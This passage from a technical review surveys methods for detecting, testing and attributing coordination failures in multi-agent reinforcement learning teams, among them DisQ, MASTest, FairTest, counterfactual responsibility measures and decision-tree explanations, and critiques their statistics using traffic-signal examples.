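| StarCraft, 3 agents, MADDPG | 47.7% | 53.2% | 54.5% |
| StarCraft, 3 agents, HATRPO | 52.7% | 45.7% | 59.7% |

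The prediction works fairly well in Simple Spread and poorly in StarCraft. According to the text, instability beats the ordinary measures by more than 20 points "in most cases", but in the table it does so in five of twelve comparisons. The text also describes the results as "decisively above chance". With 600 StarCraft pairs, 54.5 per cent is only about 2.2 standard errors above 50, and even that figure assumes that pairs from the same episode are independent.

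These results do not show whether the curvature is useful, because critical moments differ from robust ones in both sensitivity and curvature. Sensitivity alone might predict instability just as well. Running the same attacks at moments of high sensitivity but negative curvature would separate their effects.

Changes in the critic's value estimate were also surprisingly poor at confirming Stage 2's predictions. In several rows they did no better than chance, even though Stage 2 derives those predictions from the critic. The team reward may be masking the instability, or the instability may not harm the team's performance, in which case an operator would have little reason to act on it.

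### One shared reward makes the arrows ambiguous

What agent 1's critic estimates determines whether an arrow from agent 3 to agent 1 shows that agent 3 affected agent 1 in particular. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017), which introduced MADDPG, gives each agent a separate critic so that agents can have different or conflicting rewards. In Simple Spread, all agents have the same reward. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) points out that the released code first assigns the collision penalty to the agents that collide and then shares it among the team. Some later versions of the game can keep that penalty separate.

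With a fully shared reward, all five critics estimate the same future team reward. If they were perfect, a change in agent 3's action at any given moment would change all their estimates equally. The arrows from agent 3 to its teammates would then differ only because Stage 1 flagged those teammates at different times. In practice, any other differences between the arrows may reflect errors in the critics' training as much as routes of influence.

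*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes a cooperative form of MADDPG with a single critic for the whole team, where the effects would be exactly equal. It adds that MADDPG is no longer widely used, although centralised critics are. The graph would be more informative on a road where each signal has a local reward and a critic trained on it, because an arrow from B to C would then show B's effect on C's own queues.

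### Finding a suitable critic

Stage 2 needs a critic whose output can be differentiated with respect to B's action, and HATRPO does not have one. The pseudocode in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has one value network for the whole team, which estimates the value of a state without taking actions as input. The arrows for HATRPO therefore come from a separately fitted probe critic that the agents never trained with, and their quality depends on whether B's actions varied enough in the recorded runs.

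A critic that takes actions as input may still be unsuitable. Shefin and colleagues list the need for a differentiable critic as a limitation, but the critic also needs nonzero second derivatives with respect to its inputs. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) shows that these are zero almost everywhere when a network uses only linear layers and ReLU units. With such a critic, directional curvature would be zero at practically every step, so the influence scores would all be zero and the traceback would have no influence to follow. The critics in the published cases had positive curvature, so they presumably contained some smooth component. An operator with a ReLU critic would have to fit a smooth one or measure the change over a finite step, as in the Atari test.

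Discrete actions are also difficult to analyse because they can't change by small amounts. A traffic signal picks one of four phases and can't move slightly from phase 1 towards phase 3. The usual solution is to replace the choice with a list of weights, so that the program can compute the effect of shifting a little weight from one phase to another. But no signal ever shows 90 per cent of one phase and 10 per cent of another, so the critic may have had little training data on such mixtures. Shefin and colleagues suggest that a better form of this approximation, or a probe critic, could improve the StarCraft results.

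### What the tests leave out

Every run had exactly one disturbed agent. The traceback also assumes this, so it would identify a single source even if two traffic signals lost their sensors at once. In a coordination failure, such as two inverters that both overcorrect the voltage, no single agent is at fault. The method could still flag one of them, and a repair crew could be sent to a working device. A crash that blocks the road might have the same result, since the first agent to react would become the candidate.

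The accuracy figures also cover only disturbed runs, so they do not measure how often Stage 1 would flag an agent when nothing is wrong. This false-alarm rate matters most where failures are rare.

The experiments do not compare the curvature method with any other. An action-prediction detector could have served as a simple baseline by naming the agent whose normality score fell below its threshold first. For these attacks, replaying the logged observations through each policy might have been enough, because a replay can expose a replaced action at the first disturbed step. The curvature method would be more valuable for false sensor readings, which a replay misses, but the experiments did not include them.

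Computation grows with the size of the team, though it need not rule the method out. The 67 speed limit signs on Interstate 24 form 4,422 ordered pairs, but Stage 2 only has to examine the flagged agents. Each flagged agent requires 330 pairs of derivatives (66 teammates × 5 steps), or far fewer if Stage 2 considers only nearby signs. The critic is a larger obstacle, because it would have to estimate the separate effects of 67 agents from runs where neighbouring signs usually change together. The researchers plan to relax the single-source assumption and to test online detection on larger, more varied teams and in real deployments.

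### Follow-up work

As of October 2026, no follow-up seems to have applied or tested the method on other reinforcement-learning teams. The nearest recent work is on teams of agents built on large language models. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes the same basic problem in these teams, where a small local error, such as a false statement by one agent, spreads through the team and becomes hard to trace to its origin. The survey defines failure attribution as finding the responsible agents and the critical steps from the complete record of a run.

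*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents DuoTrace, which also detects failures before attributing them. It looks for abnormal runs, then passes the relevant part of the record to a language model, which names the agent and step at fault. The paper adds DuoTrace to six existing attribution methods and reports that it improves accuracy by 11.2 per cent in identifying agents and 7.7 per cent in identifying steps. Shefin and colleagues have not yet reported such a comparison. DuoTrace depends on the meaning of the agents' recorded steps, so it would need substantial changes before it could trace a fault through queue lengths or voltages.

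## Finding coordination failures before deployment from disagreeing value estimates

Developers can look for failures in a simulator before the agents control anything real. Simulation suits coordination failures, in which the agents' choices clash although no agent is broken, because a test can keep the agents fixed and vary only the starting situation. The main obstacle is the number of runs required. If one starting situation in a thousand leads to a jam, random testing needs about a thousand runs to find one.

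### Searching for bad starting situations

Search-based testing uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones. For three traffic signals, a genetic algorithm could work like this:

1. Generate 200 random starting situations, each a list of queue lengths.
2. Run the team from each one and record the total reward.
3. Keep the two situations with the lowest rewards as parents.
4. Create 200 new situations by taking each queue length from one parent or the other, then slightly changing about one number in ten.
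5. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Gross and colleagues use these settings, with the agents' positions in place of queue lengths. Their budget of 1,000 runs allows only five generations.

Their search is also noisy because it controls only the starting positions. The simulator redraws everything else, such as the landmarks, for each run. Starting positions account for 7.0 per cent of the variation in reward in two-agent Simple Spread, and for 0.4 per cent in Knight Wizard Zombies, a game the researchers built. A start may have ended badly because of the simulator's random draws, which its offspring do not inherit. The researchers therefore treat the results of their genetic search as a lower bound on what such a search could find.

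### The value gap

DisQ, short for "disagreeing Q-values", is a filter that Gross and colleagues add to random or genetic testing. It predicts which starts are worth simulating by comparing the agents' estimates of future reward. For a starting state s, it takes each agent's highest Q-value and adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

D(s) = Σ |Qᵢᵐᵃˣ − Qⱼᵐᵃˣ|, over all pairs i < j.

In the researchers' example, one agent's best action has an estimated return of 100 and the other's has 20, so D is 80. Adding a third agent with an estimate of 90 would raise D to 80 + 10 + 70 = 160. The agents trained on the same reward, so the researchers treat a large difference as a contradiction and a sign that the agents may miscoordinate.

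A value gap exists when D exceeds its 90th percentile over 25 initial runs. About one start in ten should exceed this threshold, but 25 runs estimate it only roughly. Over many repeated calibrations, the share of starts above the threshold averaged 12.8 per cent and usually fell between 4.4 and 24.6 per cent.

Random testing with DisQ skips every starting state that shows no gap between the agents' value estimates. Genetic testing with DisQ gives these states the worst possible fitness, so they do not become parents. Checking for a gap evaluates each agent's network once and needs no simulation, so it saves the most time when simulated runs are long.

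DisQ needs a shared reward and separate action values for each agent. The speed limit policy on Interstate 24 has neither, because each sign maximises its own reward and MAPPO does not learn action values.

### Better than random, but not always better than genetic search

The researchers tested DisQ in four games: Simple Spread with two to six agents, Speaker Listener, Knight Wizard Zombies and Coin Collector, where two agents gather coins on a grid. They trained one set of teams with a shared network and another with separate networks, which gives 16 combinations. Each testing method had a budget of 1,000 starts, though DisQ skipped most of them. The researchers repeated each test 25 times.

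Because a failure here is a run in the lowest 5 per cent under random testing, random testing finds about 1,250 failures in 25,000 runs by definition. The table shows the share of executed runs that failed in five of the combinations:

| Team | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener, separate networks | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Simple Spread, 2 agents, separate networks | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
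| Simple Spread, 3 agents, shared network | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| Simple Spread, 4 agents, shared network | 5.0% | 7.0% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, separate networks | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 5.5% |

DisQ performed best in Speaker Listener with separate networks. Genetic testing with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 runs, or one in every 4.4, compared with one in 20 for random testing. Plain genetic testing found more failures in total, 2,691, but needed 25,000 runs. DisQ is therefore useful if simulation is slow, while a developer with a fast simulator might find more failures without it.

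In three-agent Simple Spread with a shared network, DisQ made random testing less effective at finding failures. The odds of failure among the runs it selected were 0.67 times the odds under random testing alone. DisQ weakened the genetic search even more, reducing its failure rate from 20.7 to 5.9 per cent. In Knight Wizard Zombies, DisQ made no significant difference to the failure rate.

Adding DisQ to random testing significantly raised the failure rate in ten of the 16 combinations and significantly lowered it in one. Adding it to genetic testing raised the rate in eight and lowered it in the other eight. By failure rate, DisQ therefore improved only random testing in most combinations, although the paper concludes that it improved both methods in most.

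The 25 repetitions apparently all test the same trained team, so they do not show how much the results depend on the training run. There is some sign that the results do depend on it, because the odds ratio for random testing with DisQ on two-agent Simple Spread with a shared network was 1.11 in the main comparison and 1.58 in a later experiment with a fully trained team.

DisQ also depends on good value estimates. In the same later experiment, the odds ratio was just 0.53 for a team that had received only a tenth of the training. That team's average reward was −193, compared with −57 after full training, so a developer would have noticed the problem without DisQ.

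### Gaps that open during a run

DisQ examines only the starting state, but agents can begin with similar estimates and diverge later. Gross and colleagues therefore tracked the gap throughout 5,000 runs in each of four cases. They divided the failing runs by when the gap first exceeded the threshold:

| Team | At the start | Only later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 2 agents, separate networks | 22.3% | 59.5% | 18.2% |
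| Simple Spread, 2 agents, shared network | 16.3% | 9.9% | 73.8% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, separate networks | 6.0% | 31.2% | 62.8% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, shared network | 10.7% | 3.8% | 85.4% |

About 10 per cent of all runs have a gap at the start, so the first column is informative only where it is well above 10 per cent. This explains why DisQ made no difference in Knight Wizard Zombies.

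Based on the first row, the gap could be used as a live alarm, with each agent sending only one number per step to a central monitor. With separate networks in Simple Spread, the alarm would go off in 81.8 per cent of failing runs, but also in 37.6 per cent of the others. If 50 of 1,000 runs failed, there would be about 41 correct alarms and 357 false ones, so only about one alarm in ten would be right. With a shared network, where only the agents' observations can make their estimates differ, the alarm would be almost useless because it would go off in 26.2 per cent of failing runs and 25.2 per cent of the others.

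The experiment also does not show how much warning the alarm would give. Failure is defined as a low total reward, so a failing run has no definite moment of failure, and a gap that opens late may result from trouble that has already begun.

### Agents can disagree and both be right

Agents that share a reward can have different value estimates that are all correct, because they may estimate the return from different observations.

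Suppose one run in 20 has traffic leaving a stadium. The team's return is −100 in those runs and −20 in the rest, even if every signal does the best it can. Signal A can detect the stadium traffic at the start, but signal C cannot, so C's best estimate of the return is always 0.05 × (−100) + 0.95 × (−20) = −24.

| Situation | A's estimate | C's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stadium traffic | −100 | −24 | 76 |
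| Ordinary traffic | −20 | −24 | 4 |

A threshold at the 90th percentile would normally be 4, so DisQ would select exactly the stadium runs. These runs also have the lowest reward, so DisQ would appear to detect coordination failures perfectly, even though no agent had made a mistake.

Something similar may explain the strong results in Speaker Listener. In the standard version of that game, the speaker observes only which landmark is the goal, so its starting estimate can take just a few values. The gap depends mostly on the listener's estimate, which could be low because the landmarks are far away. In Simple Spread, every agent observes the positions of all landmarks and teammates, so a gap is better evidence of a flawed estimate. DisQ was also less effective there. With random starts, 3.4 to 8.5 per cent of the selected runs failed, compared with about 11 per cent in Speaker Listener.

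Unequal information can also make DisQ select unusually good runs. In Coin Collector with a shared network, adding DisQ to random testing raised both the failure rate, from 8.6 to 13.2 per cent, and the average reward. Gross and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the genetic algorithm generates tests, but that cannot explain why it also appeared with random testing.

Conversely, agents' value estimates can agree even when their actions conflict. If two robots approach a narrow doorway and each one's estimate is based on the other waiting, both estimates are high and the gap between them is zero.

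The two cases that the researchers examine in detail also leave room for a simpler explanation than disagreement. Both come from two-agent Simple Spread:

- With a shared network, the estimates were around −40 and differed by 4.5, against a threshold of 3.79. The run ended at −83. Both estimates were therefore about 40 points too high, and the disagreement was small by comparison. Part of the error may come from discounting, since Q-values give later rewards less weight than the run's total does.
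- With separate networks, the estimates were around −95 and differed by 9.57, against a threshold of 6.79. The run ended at −107. The team's average reward was −34.5, so either agent's estimate alone would have predicted a bad run.

A developer could therefore skip the comparison and simulate the starts with the lowest estimates. The researchers did not test this rule, so it is unclear how much the disagreement adds. Larger gaps did go with lower average rewards, with a rank correlation of −0.95 or stronger for random starts, but those are averages over many runs. With separate networks in two-agent Simple Spread, only about one in twelve of the runs that DisQ selected failed.

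### Low reward is not the same as a mistake or an accident

These experiments count a run as a failure if its reward is low, even if there was no clash or accident. Collisions and wrong landmarks were more common in failing runs, which links them to low reward but not to the value gap. Gross and colleagues do not report whether runs with a gap had more collisions, which would test DisQ more directly.

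A low return may also mean only that the starting conditions were hard. Regret accounts for this by measuring the difference between the best achievable return and the actual one. If a run earns −80 when the best possible return was −75, its regret is only 5. A run that earns −50 when −20 was possible has a regret of 30, so it contains the bigger mistake despite its higher return. The best possible return is usually unknown, so a tester has to estimate it.

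*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, 2023) uses regret to search for varied situations that a trained team handles badly. The search exposed tactical errors in TiZero, a leading system for simulated eleven-a-side football that had trained for 45 days.

### Searching for different kinds of failure

A genetic algorithm tends to produce variations on the worst cases it has found. The 1,008 failures in Speaker Listener could therefore come from a few weaknesses, and Gross and colleagues' measure cannot distinguish a repeated weakness from a new one.

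*Enhancing multi-agent system testing with diversity-guided exploration and adaptive critical state exploitation* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents MASTest, which looks for both failures and behaviour that differs from earlier tests. It measures this difference for individual agents and for the whole team, and it changes actions at critical moments to provoke new failures. According to *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), MASTest compares behaviour by dividing the possible states into a grid and treating states in the same cell as alike.

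Ma and colleagues found that MASTest revealed 71 to 300 per cent more failure patterns than other methods in a cooperative navigation game, and 50 to 500 per cent more in StarCraft II. Because MASTest changes actions, some of these failures may require a move that the trained team would never make. Such failures are more relevant to an operator worried about faulty actuators than to one looking for clashes between working agents. MASTest also must run each test before measuring its variety, whereas DisQ can reject a starting state before running a test from it. Gross and colleagues do not compare the two methods experimentally.

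A later comparison was much less favourable to MASTest. *FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026) searches for runs in which the agents' individual rewards are very uneven. It measures evenness with Jain's index, (Σxᵢ)² / (N Σxᵢ²), where xᵢ is agent i's total reward and N is the number of agents. Rewards of 10, 10 and 10 give an index of 1, while 10, 10 and 0 give 400/600, or 0.67. A road operator could use the index to find runs where the total delay is acceptable but nearly all of it occurs at one junction.

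MASTest found fewer unfair runs on average than random testing in all six tested combinations of game and training algorithm. In Level-Based Foraging with independent Q-learning, MASTest averaged 4,323 and random testing 4,702, but MASTest's results varied greatly between repetitions. Its unfair runs also covered only 6.4 per cent of the cells in a grid of possible states, compared with 88.8 per cent for random testing. This is surprising for a method designed for variety, though it was not designed to find unfairness.

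Wang and Xie report that their method, FairTest, found the most unfair runs in every combination, but it seems to have had more runs than the other methods. In Level-Based Foraging, it found an average of 20,592 unfair runs, more than its stated budget of 18,000 runs. Each of its three rounds begins with 7,500 random runs, and these 22,500 runs appear not to count towards the budget. The other methods had 18,000 runs in total.

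### Which agents a team can least afford to lose

Another kind of test before deployment aims to identify the agents that would do the most damage if they failed. In *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) try to find the group of a given size whose worst possible behaviour would lower the team's reward most. A team of 64 has about 4.4 billion possible groups of eight, and testing each group properly requires training its members to do as much harm as possible.

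The method avoids most of this training by learning to estimate the damage from recordings of normal runs. It estimates each agent's future reward and subtracts a penalty at every step, proportional to ε + ξ + εξ, where ε is 1 for a compromised agent and 0 for an intact one, and ξ is the compromised share of the team. If one of 64 agents is compromised, this factor is about 0.016 for each intact agent and 1.03 for the compromised one. A simple version then builds the group one agent at a time, adding the agent that lowers the team's average estimate most. Another version uses reinforcement learning to choose the group.

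Li and colleagues tested the two versions on simulated battles, taxi fleets and a rule-based model of moving particles, with 50 to 400 agents. In 17 of 18 tests, at least one version found a more damaging group than any of the five alternatives did. The estimated damage also correlated strongly with the result of training the attack, at 0.97 in the battle game and 0.91 in the taxi game.

The advantage over choosing agents at random varied. With 8 of 64 agents compromised in the battle game, the team's reward was 298 for random groups and 282 for groups chosen by the better version, a small difference compared with the standard deviation of 77 for random groups. The difference was much clearer with 18 of 144 compromised, where the rewards were 731 and 505.

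The estimates can also be used to map which agents in a team are most critical. In the battle game, these were the agents close to the enemy, and in the taxi game they were the ones near the centre, where most ride requests occur. An operator could use such a map to decide where to put backup equipment or closer monitoring. The method needs recordings of every agent's states and actions, but not the policies, so it could work on a system from an outside supplier.

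As published, however, the formula accounts for how many teammates are compromised but not which ones. It therefore estimates the damage from a compromised group as a fixed amount for the group's size plus a separate amount for each member, which misses agents that back each other up. If either of two batteries can keep a neighbourhood supplied, losing one does little harm but losing both causes a blackout, and the formula has no term for that pair. The researchers also map how one compromised agent affects its teammates, but under their formula the map would be the same whichever agent was compromised.

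## Explaining who caused a failure

When traffic locks up on the three-signal road, "Did signal B cause it?" can mean several things. Each kind of explanation answers a different version of the question:

| Kind of explanation | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Shapley value | How much does B add to the team's result on average? |
| Counterfactual test | Would the jam have formed if B had acted differently? |
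| Agent-specific effect | How much of the effect of B's action came through C's reaction to it? |
| Policy summary or query | Which agents do which tasks, in what order and under what conditions? |
| Decision tree | Which simple rules pick nearly the same actions as B's network? |

### Dividing the reward by average contribution

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, measures each agent's contribution as the reward it adds when agents join the team one at a time, averaged over every possible joining order. *MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) credits Heuillet and others with adapting it to MARL.

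Suppose agents 1 and 2 together earn 6, agents 1 and 3 together earn 6, all three earn 12, and any other group earns nothing.

| Order of arrival | Agent 1 adds | Agent 2 adds | Agent 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The shares are 6, 3 and 3, which add up to the team's 12. They describe what the agents normally contribute, so they stay the same whichever agent goes wrong first in a run.

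Recomputing the shares after a fault may not identify the faulty agent either. If agent 3 breaks down and adds nothing to any group, the team earns 6 and the shares become 3, 3 and 0. Agents 1 and 3 have each lost 3, although nothing is wrong with agent 1. The numbers would be the same if agent 1 were at fault because it had stopped cooperating with agent 3.

The calculation also needs a value for every possible group, and the 67 speed limit signs on Interstate 24 form about 1.5 × 10²⁰ groups. Sampling the orders of arrival gives an estimate. Deciding what an "absent" agent does is harder, because a traffic signal has to show something. Replacing the signal's choices with a fixed timetable will give different shares from replacing them with random choices.

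### Would a different action have prevented the failure?

Counterfactual methods examine one particular run. The simplest is the but-for test used in law, which treats an action as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, extend it to sets of actions. A set is a but-for cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

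1. The agents took these actions, and the outcome happened.
2. Some other choice of these actions would have avoided the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

Testing one action at a time misses the cause when more than one agent's action was enough to produce the failure. Suppose signals A and B each release a platoon of cars into the same short road at the same moment, and either platoon is enough to block it. If A had waited, B's cars would still have blocked the road, and vice versa, so the test identifies neither signal as a cause. Testing sets of actions identifies the pair as the cause, because the road would have stayed open if both had waited.

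Treating a set of actions as the cause creates a new problem when one agent reacts to another. Suppose B releases its cars first, and A sees them and waits. If B had waited, A would have released its own cars and blocked the road anyway. Preventing the jam therefore requires B to wait and A to keep waiting, so the but-for test includes both agents' actions in the cause, which is odd because A did nothing wrong in the real run.

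Triantafyllou and colleagues solve this by splitting the set in two. An action belongs to the actual cause only if its agent would have had the same information in the alternative run as in the real one. The remaining actions form the contingency, which must also be held in place. B acts first, so its information is the same in both runs and its action is the cause. A would have seen an empty road in the alternative run, so its action is part of the contingency.

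An agent's degree of responsibility, which Chockler and Halpern introduced, is the largest m/k over all such sets. Here m is the number of the agent's own actions in the cause, and k is the total number of actions in the cause and the contingency. When both signals release their cars at once, each has a degree of 1/2. When A only reacts, B has a degree of 1/2 and A has a degree of 0.

*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) retells a well-known puzzle about redundancy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. If neither reacts to the other, the definition above gives each of them a responsibility of 1/2, although only Suzy's rock touched the bottle. This is because the definition depends only on which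 actions would have to change to save the bottle, and both throws would have to. To find out whose cars filled the road first, an operator also needs the traffic data.

The researchers also found a weakness in the most influential alternative, by Halpern and Pearl. In their example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine instead. The Halpern–Pearl definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, because putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. In traffic, the definition could similarly count a signal as a cause of a jam that a neighbouring signal would have created whatever the first one did.

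### Replaying a run with the same luck

Finding out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently requires changing its action while keeping the random events the same. Triantafyllou and colleagues write each new state as a fixed function of the old state, the agents' actions and random noise. They then replace an action, keep the noise and recompute the run.

The answer depends on how the model represents chance. Suppose a queue clears half the time under either phase 1 or phase 3 at B. In the real run, B showed phase 1 and the queue did not clear. If the same random events decide the outcome under both phases, the queue would not have cleared under phase 3 either. If the events that stop the queue from clearing under phase 1 let it clear under phase 3, then phase 3 would have worked. Ordinary traffic records fit both models equally well, so collecting more of them cannot show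 which is correct. The researchers choose a type of model that rules out one kind of counterintuitive answer, but this choice is still an assumption.

A simulator avoids the problem if it stores its random numbers and gives the same ones to the same drivers in the rerun, but nobody can record the noise on a real road.

### Experiments with card games

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the definitions on a team version of the card game Goofspiel. In each round, every player plays one card, and the team with the higher total wins a prize. Two agents played against two opponents, and all four followed hand-written rules rather than learned policies. The researchers looked for the causes of runs that the agents did not win.

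One five-round game ended in a 0–0 draw. Even counting only sets of up to four actions, there were 19 ways the agents could have changed their play and won. Agent 0 could have won by playing a different first card, so its degree of responsibility is 1. Agent 1 always needed one more change, so it scores 1/2. The researchers also propose measures that use all the sets instead of only the one that gives an agent the most responsibility, and that do not lower an agent's score for further mistakes it would have made. When one of these measures gives equal weight to all 19 sets in the paper's table, agent 0 scores about 0.32 and agent 1 about 0.61, which reverses their ranking for the same game and the same causes.

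The results also depend on how a cause is defined. In games where the two agents took 12 actions in total, the Halpern–Pearl definition wrongly counted at least two actions as causes rather than contingencies in half of the runs. Correcting such errors in this definition and in the but-for definition changed the agents' scores, and the largest total change ranged from 50 to 112 per cent, depending on the measure.

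Checking every set of changes quickly becomes impractical, so Triantafyllou and Radanovic use Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly tests the changes that have looked promising so far. It also skips any set that contains a smaller one already known to change the outcome. In ten-card Euchre, the search found the exact scores within 420,000 simulated steps, whereas checking every set could take more than 10 billion.

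Those results assume that the noise is known. When the researchers had to infer it from the record of the game, both agents' scores were off by at most 0.25 in more than 75 per cent of runs. Scores range from 0 to 1, so errors of that size can reverse the two agents' ranking. More computation might not help, because the record may contain too little information about the noise.

The paper names traffic lights and warehouse robots as possible uses, but these are much larger problems. The signs on Interstate 24 make 8,040 decisions an hour, which gives about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ possible groups of four decisions. An investigator would have to narrow the search first, for example to the few signs and minutes that a detector has flagged.

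### Tracing an effect through teammates

B's action can cause harm directly or through its teammates' reactions. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) introduces a way to measure the part of the harm that passes through a chosen group of agents. In the replay, the agents in the group react to the changed action, while all other agents repeat what they did in the real run.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) uses the Shapley value to divide this effect among the agents. Suppose that if B had switched later, its teammates' reactions would have saved 20 minutes of delay in total. A's reaction alone would have saved 4 minutes, and C's alone would have saved 10. A's share is the average of what it saves alone (4) and what it adds to C's reaction (20 − 10 = 10), which is 7 minutes. C's share is the average of 10 and 16 (20 − 4), which is 13 minutes.

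This use of the Shapley value concerns a particular failure, because it divides the effect of one action in one run. The paper restates a theorem by Young that this is the only division with four properties, including that the shares add up to the total and that agents with identical effects get equal shares.

Such shares would serve much the same purpose as the contagion graph of Shefin and colleagues, but they measure the effect on the actual outcome instead of on a critic's estimate. However, they require a model for replaying the run. *Agent-Specific Effects* lists multi-agent reinforcement learning among the uses still to be investigated.

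### Summaries of who does what, and when

An operator may also want to understand how the team normally works. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summarise a run in a Hasse diagram, which shows which tasks came before others. Their earlier methods, including one from 2023 for answering questions about the order of events, were mainly for centrally controlled teams.

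Suppose robot 1 clears a corridor and then lifts a pallet together with robot 2, which has charged its battery first. Robot 3 sorts parcels elsewhere. The program builds the diagram like this:

1. List each robot's tasks in the order it completed them.
2. Draw each task once, labelled with every robot that took part.
3. Draw an arrow from each task to the same robot's next task.
4. Delete any arrow that a longer path makes unnecessary.

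Arrows lead to the pallet from the corridor and the charging. No path connects the parcels to the pallet, because the robots' separate records do not show which task finished first.

The method also answers three types of question about a set of such diagrams, including "when" and "what" questions. To answer "When do robots 1 and 2 lift the pallet?", it finds the shortest logical formula that separates this event from the others. The answer might be that the corridor must be clear, robot 2 must have charged, and the parcels *may* need to be sorted. "What" questions are about which tasks come next.

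"Why not" questions come closest to diagnosing a failure. For example, if a user asks why the robots did not lift the pallet when the corridor was clear, the answer could be "robot 2 may need to charge." This tells the user which condition may be missing, but not whether robot 2 is broken, another robot is blocking the charger or robot 1 failed to make room. The answers are also based on patterns in past runs, so a common but unnecessary behavior can look like a requirement.

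In the largest search-and-rescue test, with nine agents and seven tasks, each diagram had 8 nodes. The alternative, a separate graph for each agent, had 534 nodes in total. This comparison favors the diagrams, because each one covers a single run while the alternative covers 100. All 100 runs produced different diagrams, so a full set would have about 800 nodes. The answers can also be vague. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the answers to "When" questions contained 153 conditions, all marked as uncertain.

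### Recurring joint behaviour

Wai and colleagues look for actions that several agents repeatedly take together. Their method, MEASE, stores recorded runs in a memory that groups similar sequences. It then divides the runs into time intervals and keeps the actions that at least M agents performed in each interval. After merging repeated actions, it might produce a plan such as "three robots move north eight times, then attack".

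The filter that shortens the plan could hide a failure. If M is 2 and one robot turns south while its teammates go north, the plan leaves out the robot an investigator is looking for. Setting M to 1 would keep that robot but lengthen the plan. The method also assumes that all agents are of the same type and choose from the same actions, which would exclude a grid with both batteries and substations.

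### Decision trees that imitate the policies

A decision tree for a traffic signal could contain a rule such as "if the northern queue is longer than 8 and the road to C is less than half full, choose phase 3", which an engineer can read and check directly. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) points out that maps of the most important inputs can't be checked this way, because they highlight parts of the situation without showing how the policy uses them. Feature importance for grid failures has a similar limit.

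Their method, HydraViper, trains one tree per agent to imitate its neural network:

1. Run the team and record what the agents observe.
2. Give more weight to situations where the best and worst joint actions differ most in estimated reward.
3. Label each observation with the action that the neural network would take.
4. Train new trees on the weighted data.
5. Run the team with these trees and repeat.

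Test runs at the end determine which version of the trees performs best. The trees have to be trained together because each one will have to cope with its teammates' mistakes. A tree for B trained only alongside C's neural network may do badly alongside C's tree. One earlier method trained the trees separately and lost performance, while another trained them jointly but was slow. Chen and colleagues report that HydraViper matches the performance of the best earlier methods in a fraction of the time, in standard coordination games and in traffic signal control. One of their test networks was a simulated corridor of seven junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany.

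An operator can use the trees to explain the neural networks or to replace them. If the trees control the signals, their rules are the actual policy, so they accurately explain each signal's actions. Even then, the rules don't show which agent failed first.

### What the user studies tested

Three studies measured how well people understood these explanations:

| Explanation | Participants | What they did | Result |
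|---|---|---|---|
| Hasse-diagram summaries (Boggess and colleagues) | 20 | Answered 12 questions about which robots do which tasks, and in what order | 4.25 of 6 right, against 3.1 of 6 with the alternative |
| Answers to queries (Boggess and colleagues) | 21 | Answered 12 questions predicting what robots would do | More right answers for all three types of question |
| Recurring joint behaviour (Wai and colleagues) | 31 | Assessed explanations of team behaviour | Wai and colleagues report that the explanations were clear and useful |

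Boggess and colleagues recruited participants through university mailing lists, and the average ages were about 23 and 24. The results may not apply to the people who run a traffic management centre, who know far more about the system and work under time pressure. The researchers also knew of no existing method for decentralised teams, so they adapted the alternatives from single-agent methods themselves. Their earlier paper, *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), likewise used multiple-choice questions about how robots behave in search and rescue.

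None of the questions that Boggess and colleagues describe asked participants to discover a failure or work out which agent caused it. In the "Why not" questions, which came closest, participants saw a map on which the robots had failed to do a task, read why, and then predicted what would happen on another map. Wai and colleagues present their study as evidence of clarity and usefulness, rather than of people's ability to find faults.

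A more relevant test would show operators recordings of runs with a known fault and measure how often and how quickly they identified the agent responsible, with and without the explanation. This evidence also matters for legal oversight, because a person who must notice anomalies needs more than a description of normal behaviour.

The ratings are a poor substitute for such a test. In the study of summaries, participants learned their own scores before rating the explanations. They had answered over a third more questions correctly with the Hasse-diagram summaries, yet rated them significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness. Boggess and colleagues suggest that the flowchart style of the alternative was more familiar. People can probably also rate an explanation highly when it has not helped them.

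### When a convincing explanation is wrong

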